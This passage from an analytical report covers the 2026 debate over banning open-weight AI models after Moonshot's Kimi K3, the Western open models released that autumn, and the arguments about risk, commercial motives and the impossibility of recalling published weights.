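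Several participants had a financial interest in the outcome. Trump's adviser David Sacks warned that the leading closed developers were trying to use the government to eliminate open competitors. Raffi Krikorian, technology chief at Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, told Axios that those companies would hardly lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious threat. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". Anthropic opposed a ban on open models but wanted safety tests for all models, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

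*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that the debate had spread through Silicon Valley by 28 July. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

Gordon had suggested that K3 might also lead the government to loosen its controls on American developers so that they could stay ahead. The government would then have been making the "already out there" argument on behalf of a whole industry. If officials had accepted that argument in July because of headlines about a "Mythos-level" Chinese model, they would have allowed the release of real exploit-building ability in response to a model that hadn't shown any.

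### Western open models in the autumn

Several Western companies then announced or released large open models. By 7 October there were enough that Capelouto (2026) called it a race in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*. The table covers the main models that followed K3.

| Developer | Model | Date in 2026 | How Moonshot's models came up | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
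| Meta | Muse Glimmer | 10 August | As competitors to beat | Keeping AI out of a few companies' control, American leadership |
| Reflection AI | Beam | Announced 5 October, weights 16 October | In performance comparisons | Lower cost per task, customers' ownership of their AI |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Announced 6 October, weights not out by 17 October | In performance comparisons | Challenging the Chinese lead in open models |
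| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Not mentioned in the announcement | Access for everyone, progress in safety research |

Meta announced its change of course in August. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to be better. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

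When the larger model came out in October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta did not compare the model's risks with K3's. Lambert judged that Muse Spark Open performed below both K3 and GLM-5.3, so Meta could have argued that the model added little to what anyone could already download.

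Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the first Muse Spark probably reached the "high risk" category in chemistry and biology before safeguards were added. Meta released that model through its own service, where it could add layers of protection. It recommends that people who run Muse Spark Open add further guardrails, but it can't make them do so. In the announcement, Meta didn't mention testing a version with the safety training removed, though it promised a full evaluation report later.

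Reflection AI, an American startup, was moving towards Beam long before K3. It originally planned to build on other Western companies' open models. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026), a Chinese report on the new Western models, recounts the founders' explanation that they decided to train their own after DeepSeek released V3 and no Western equivalent appeared. Reflection's chief executive argued that people can own their AI only if it is open, and *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) identified GLM-5.2 as the company's main target. Beam scored 44.4 on a test of programming agents, level with GLM-5.2's 44.0 but far below K3's 68.0. Reflection therefore stressed cost, and *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) described its bet that customers would care most about how much text a model has to produce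 to finish a task.

There was clearly a market for open models. 褚 reported that they handled 56% of the text passing through one large American gateway in August, up from less than 10% the previous December. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) described Beam as an option for companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models.

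The reasons these developers gave were about the gain from releasing and the loss from staying out (G and L in the earlier formula), not the chance of danger (p) or the added harm (H). None of them is known to have argued that K3 showed open releases to be safe, or that K3 had already created the danger.

The sequence alone does not show an information cascade, and nothing on record suggests that Meta or Reflection disregarded its own test results because of K3. Meta said its model had passed the company's own tests, and Reflection was still finishing its safety tests when it announced Beam, 11 days before it published the weights. Some of the companies were also committed to open models before K3. The American startup Thinking Machines released its open model Inkling on 15 July, a day before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot did influence Inkling by supplying a tool, since Thinking Machines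 had used the older Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the model's early training data.

K3 may still have affected the timing, or helped executives to justify the cost in private discussions.

### Open weights after release

Moonshot can improve K3 or stop offering it through its own service, but it can't recall the weights it has published. The institutes released their first results four days before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. If they had found that K3 could build exploits as well as Mythos 5, Moonshot could still have held the weights back. After the release, a similar finding could only have helped defenders prepare. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence requires some companies that sell access to K3 to sign a separate agreement. Such terms may bring in revenue, but they won't deter criminals.

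Moonshot also had strong commercial reasons to publish. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let a company in that position use hardware that other providers have already built. Customers gain too, since Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of K3's output, compared with $50 for Fable 5, and companies can run the model themselves without sending their data to Moonshot.

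Mozilla argues for open models by pointing to people whom large companies neglect. Its examples are a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that works on a phone without a signal. These are good reasons to publish small or specialised models, but they do less to justify publishing one with 2.8 trillion parameters, which those farmers could not run.

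In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues more broadly that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. If a few companies control the most capable AI, everyone else has to trust them, and he sees little reason in history to expect that to go well. Open models also help security researchers, who Uren says are using them to get better at finding flaws. Whether this balance makes people safer depends on how evenly attackers and defenders benefit. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a hospital has to fix all the serious ones, and the hospital may take months to install a fix that a software company wrote in a day.

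Meta itself applies the argument only up to a point. Days before it published Muse Spark Open, it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not release its most advanced technology openly, for security and performance reasons. He also expected Chinese developers to build on Muse Spark Open, and welcomed that.
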